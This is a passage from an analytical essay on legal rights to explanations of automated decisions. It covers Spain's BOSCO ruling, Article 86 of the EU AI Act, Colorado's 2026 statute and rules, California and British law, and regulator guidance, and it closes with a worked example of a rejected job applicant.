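Spain's government kept a program called BOSCO secret even though the program only applied published rules. BOSCO determines who qualifies for an electricity discount meant for vulnerable households. An electricity company enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag without reasons. The company has to follow the result.

Civio, a nonprofit that monitors public institutions, requested BOSCO's source code in 2018. It told the courts that the program had wrongly refused widows and had asked large families for a form of consent that the law didn't require. The government eventually released a description of how the program should work and a set of test cases, but not the code. A lower court thought this was enough because refused applicants could still challenge the result under the published rules.

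On September 11, 2025, Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo (2025), ruled that Civio should have the code. It held that public authorities must explain in an understandable way how their algorithms work, which may require giving access to the code. People also need to be able to check that a program follows the law it is supposed to apply. A description can't fully establish this, because it shows what the programmers were asked to build, which may differ from what they built. Civio (2025) reports that the court was also concerned about a "multiplier effect", in which one mistake in a program can deny thousands of people a benefit.

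The ruling combines the European demand for an explanation people can understand with the Houston demand for one they can verify. Smith let the company keep its secrets, but the Spanish court ordered disclosure, which was easier because the government owned the program and didn't sell it. The government had argued that releasing the code would help hackers, but the court thought developers could usually foresee such risks and design for them.

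To understand why she got a red flag, a widow with access to the code would still need to know what data BOSCO had used about her and which condition she had failed. She may be able to get this information under the GDPR, because Spain's data protection authority decided in 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions covered by Article 22.

The Tribunal Supremo rejected Civio's argument that BOSCO was a kind of regulation. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) argues that public algorithms should nevertheless meet the same transparency standards as regulations, because they determine decisions in advance. A government that accepted this would presumably publish the code before using the program, so nobody would have to sue for it. Civio waited seven years for its ruling and, according to its *Management Report 2025*, still didn't have the code at the end of 2025.

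## New laws and technical standards that require explanations

In the Loomis and Houston cases, judges applied constitutional principles much older than the software. Legislators in Europe and the United States have since written laws specifically about automated decisions, covering both hiring and credit. Regulators and standards bodies have tried to clarify the vague parts of these laws.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

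The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its Annex III lists uses that generally count as high-risk, such as filtering job applications, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision that relied on such a system can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken".

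The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording refers to her own view of the harm, so a company probably can't refuse to explain just because it disagrees. She has to ask the deployer, the organization that used the system, even if another company built it. The right doesn't cover systems that help run critical infrastructure, or high-risk systems outside Annex III, which include much of the software in medical devices.

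Article 86 covers decisions an organization makes "on the basis of" the system's output, even if a person is involved, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. If a recruiter reads a score, thinks about it and then rejects the applicant, the decision may fall outside Article 22, but the applicant could still use Article 86.

The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR has provided much of it for decisions under Article 22, and Górski thinks the revised Consumer Credit Directive does so for credit. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society, argues that the new right may have a limited effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. That may be true for credit scores, but it is less true for hiring, where a person usually has some part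 in the decision.

The duty to explain the system's role is fairly clear. An employer would have to tell an applicant whether the software filtered, ranked or recommended people, and what the recruiter did with the result. The "main elements of the decision" could mean several things. On a narrow reading, they are the outcome and the rule that produced it, such as a score of 62 when the minimum was 70. On a broader reading, they include the facts about the applicant that lowered her score. The Act's preamble supports the broader reading, because it says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and an applicant can do little with only her score and the minimum. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, likewise insists that people must be able to use the explanation to challenge the decision.

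Even on the broader reading, the article doesn't specify how many elements are "main" or whom to compare the person with. It also has no equivalent of the American rule that a lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered. A false explanation would hardly be "meaningful", but the applicant would need a way to find out that it was false.

### The date on which Article 86 applies

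Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) told consumers in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) that the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act would apply from August 2, 2026. The right has probably applied since that date, although the EU later postponed the Act's main requirements for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. Those requirements are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the European Commission's text of the Act, consolidated as of July 27, 2026, marks no changes to the article.

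A company could object, with some force, that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III, so no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply. But Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list already exists.

The delay weakens the right even if the company is wrong. Chapter III requires that people be told when a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them, and that the makers of these systems give their customers the information they need to interpret the output. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant may not know that such a system was involved, and an employer who wants to explain the decision to her may have trouble getting the information from its supplier.

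### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new law leaves out the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk-management programs, impact assessments and detailed disclosures to consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start date.

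The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, with exemptions for many health-care organizations and insurers. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output plays more than a trivial part and affects the outcome. If the result is bad for the person, the organization must send her three things within 30 days, without waiting for her to ask:

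- a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it;
- a simple way to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of her rights to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision.

The list doesn't include the reasons for the decision. The 2024 law would have required organizations to state the principal reasons, but the legislature left that phrase out of the new one. The new statute does require the person who reconsiders a decision to have access to the "principal factors" behind the software's output. Under the statute alone, then, the reviewer is entitled to know why the applicant scored badly, but the applicant isn't.

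Her other rights have limits too. She can correct facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", and she gets a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The organization may withhold trade secrets if it tells her so. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so she can't bring her own case as CK did. He must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

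### How the attorney general's rules filled the gap

The statute left the details of the notice to the attorney general, whose office published draft rules on August 11, 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) restored the principal reasons to the notice. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips warned its clients in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that the draft went "well beyond the statute".

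Much of the draft resembles Regulation B. The draft required specific and accurate reasons, and did not accept a reference to "internal standards or policies" as enough. An organization had to disclose any fact that led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580. An organization that couldn't accurately explain why its software had influenced a decision was breaking the law. The CFPB took a similar position on black-box models in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

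The draft also went further than Regulation B. If a reason was based on an inference, the organization had to identify the inference and the personal data behind it. In one example, an employer rejects an applicant because of inferences about his socioeconomic status drawn from his employment history and location. If a reason was based on a score, the organization had to disclose the score. If information was missing, the organization had to list what it needed, such as five years of employment history.

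These are useful requirements, and a regulator can check most of them by comparing the notice with the file. But the draft sometimes counted broad reasons as specific, such as "health condition information", which wouldn't tell someone with asthma and a bad back which of the two had counted against her. It also had no method for ranking reasons. The closest it came to a reference point was letting organizations say what results other people had received.

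The department revised the draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, that the new version still went beyond the statute. One complaint was that organizations had to name each source of data, which Crenshaw argued would make the statute's phrase "types, categories, and sources" redundant. This argument seems weak, since the category of data, such as employment history, doesn't identify the company that supplied it. The practical objection is better, because a business may not know where its supplier's supplier got the data, and the October draft was written as if it did.

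Crenshaw also opposed letting people obtain their scores, because someone could use them to work out how a model operates. One applicant could learn very little from one score, though thousands who pooled their scores might learn more.

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, reports that the attorney general adopted final rules on November 19. Under the adopted text it quotes, a score or ranking is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence about what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had, and whether she had the authority to disagree.

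Crenshaw had argued against a similar presumption in the October draft because it also covered reviewers who reached the software's conclusion independently. Some employers will have to send notices about scores that didn't affect the decision. But somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and it should be the employer because it has the records.

### California and Britain

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027, but they treat human involvement in almost the opposite way from Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the two. California covers software only if it "substantially replaces" human judgment. The rules don't apply if, for example, a recruiter knows how to interpret the software's score, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to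 decide otherwise. They also cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, while Colorado has no minimum size.

People covered by California's rules can learn more about the model than Colorado's statute guarantees. They can ask how the software processed their information (including its parameters), what output it produced about them, and how the business used that output. The business must also usually let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. But an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out from software it uses only to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

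Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organizations may now make significant decisions without human involvement in most cases, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. When they do, they must give people information about the decisions made about them and let them comment, contest the decision and have a person intervene. The information requirement is a gain, because the old list of safeguards didn't include information about the individual decision. But the Act refers only to "information about decisions" and doesn't mention reasons, logic or main elements.

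British law still separately requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted those words generously in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Because Britain had already left the EU, its courts may consider the judgment but don't have to follow it. The ICO's guidance therefore matters more in Britain than guidance without legal force usually would.

### Guidance from regulators and standards bodies

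The ICO wrote its guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and published the final version in 2020. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), the consultation draft of the practical part, describes how an organization should choose among the six types of explanation. The organization should nearly always start with the rationale and with who is responsible, then add types that suit the setting and the stakes. Software that sorts complaints for a luxury retailer needs much less explanation than software that sorts patients in critical care.

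For each type of explanation, the organization collects information about its general process and about the individual outcome. It puts the most important explanations first and makes the others easy to reach. An auditor could check whether an organization had done all this, but the draft has no test of whether it was done well. Under the draft, organizations with black-box models should also make sure their explanation tools are reliable and accurate, but it doesn't specify how accurate.

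The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a more abstract approach. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues proposed that a system should:

- provide evidence or reasons for its results;
- make them understandable to the people who need them;
- make them reflect correctly how it reached the result;
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its result.

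NIST deliberately separates these principles. A system that gives an incomprehensible or false reason can meet the first but would fail the second or third. The fourth is unusual because it concerns when the system should not give an answer. Hiring software that met it would send a résumé in an unfamiliar format to a person instead of giving it a low score. The principles are goals, and NIST set no level at which a system passes.

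The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, in 2025. It describes methods for explaining models and relates them to the aims of different groups, such as developers, regulators and users, at different stages of a system's life. A company can use it to choose a method, but it mostly catalogues methods rather than setting requirements for the company to meet.

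Financial supervisors have mostly asked for explanations in proportion to the risk. EIOPA, the European insurance supervisor, wrote in an August 2025 opinion that supervisors and auditors should get a comprehensive account of the system, while customers should get a simple one about their own case. If an insurer can't fully explain a system, EIOPA expects it to compensate with other safeguards, such as closer human oversight.

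*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, goes further in accepting this trade-off. It notes that explanation tools can be inaccurate and unstable, and suggests that supervisors could let banks use a less explainable model that performs better, as long as they manage the risks. That may be sensible for a bank's internal forecasts, but it doesn't help a borrower who has been refused a loan, because other safeguards don't explain her score.

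None of this guidance sets a pass mark, even one as low as beating the random factors in FinRegLab's tests.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose Nadia applies for a job as a payroll clerk. Software scores each application out of 100, and a recruiter glances at the scores and rejects everyone below 70. Nadia gets 62. The software took off 10 points because she had never used a certain payroll program, and 12 because it predicted that she would leave within a year. It made that prediction after finding three employers in four years on her old profile on a networking site. She had worked for only two, but one had changed its name and the profile listed it twice. With the correct number of employers, the software would have taken off 2 points instead of 12, and she would have scored 72 and gotten an interview.

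The table shows what she would learn if this happened in the EU, Colorado or Britain. The figures are invented.

| | What the employer would tell Nadia |
|---|---|
| Article 86, if she asks | That software scored her application and a recruiter saw the score before rejecting her. Also the main elements of the decision, which might be only her score and the minimum, or might include the prediction and the missing skill |
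| Colorado's statute, within 30 days | That she was not selected and that software scored her application. Also how to find out which software and what types and sources of data it used, how to correct the data, and how to request a human review |
| Colorado's August draft | All of the above, plus her score of 62 and the main reasons: an inference that she would leave within a year, based on her employment history, and her lack of experience with the program |
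| The ICO's types | Why the software scored her low, who is responsible for the decision, and how the employer checked for discrimination. Possibly also what data it used and how it considered the effects on applicants |

The August draft would help Nadia most. The word "inference" and the mention of her employment history would give her a reason to request her data, where she would find the third employer. The name of the networking site would show her where the mistake came from. She couldn't make the employer correct the prediction, but she could correct the fact behind it and ask for a human review.

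Under Colorado's statute alone, Nadia could make the same discovery only if she followed the instructions without knowing that her employment history had mattered. The ICO's approach has a similar weakness. In its draft's recruitment example, the ICO treats an explanation of fairness as required but says only that an explanation of the data "might also be helpful". Those priorities make sense for an applicant who suspects discrimination, but they would be wrong for Nadia.

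The recruiter's glance also affects what the employer owes Nadia. In Colorado it triggers the presumption, so the employer would probably owe her a notice. In California and under Britain's new safeguards, the employer would want to argue that the glance was real human involvement, because that would reduce its obligations to her. That argument should fail if the glance was as brief as it sounds, but Nadia would first have to find out how long it lasted.

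Even the August draft would let the employer choose what to compare Nadia's score with, as American lenders can. If the average applicant who got an interview lost 7 points for the same prediction and only 1 for the payroll program, a comparison with that applicant would rank the program as the top reason. The employer could then decide that this was the only principal reason, add that her score drew on her "skills and employment history", and leave out the prediction. Nadia might then pay for a course in the program before thinking to check how many employers the software had counted.
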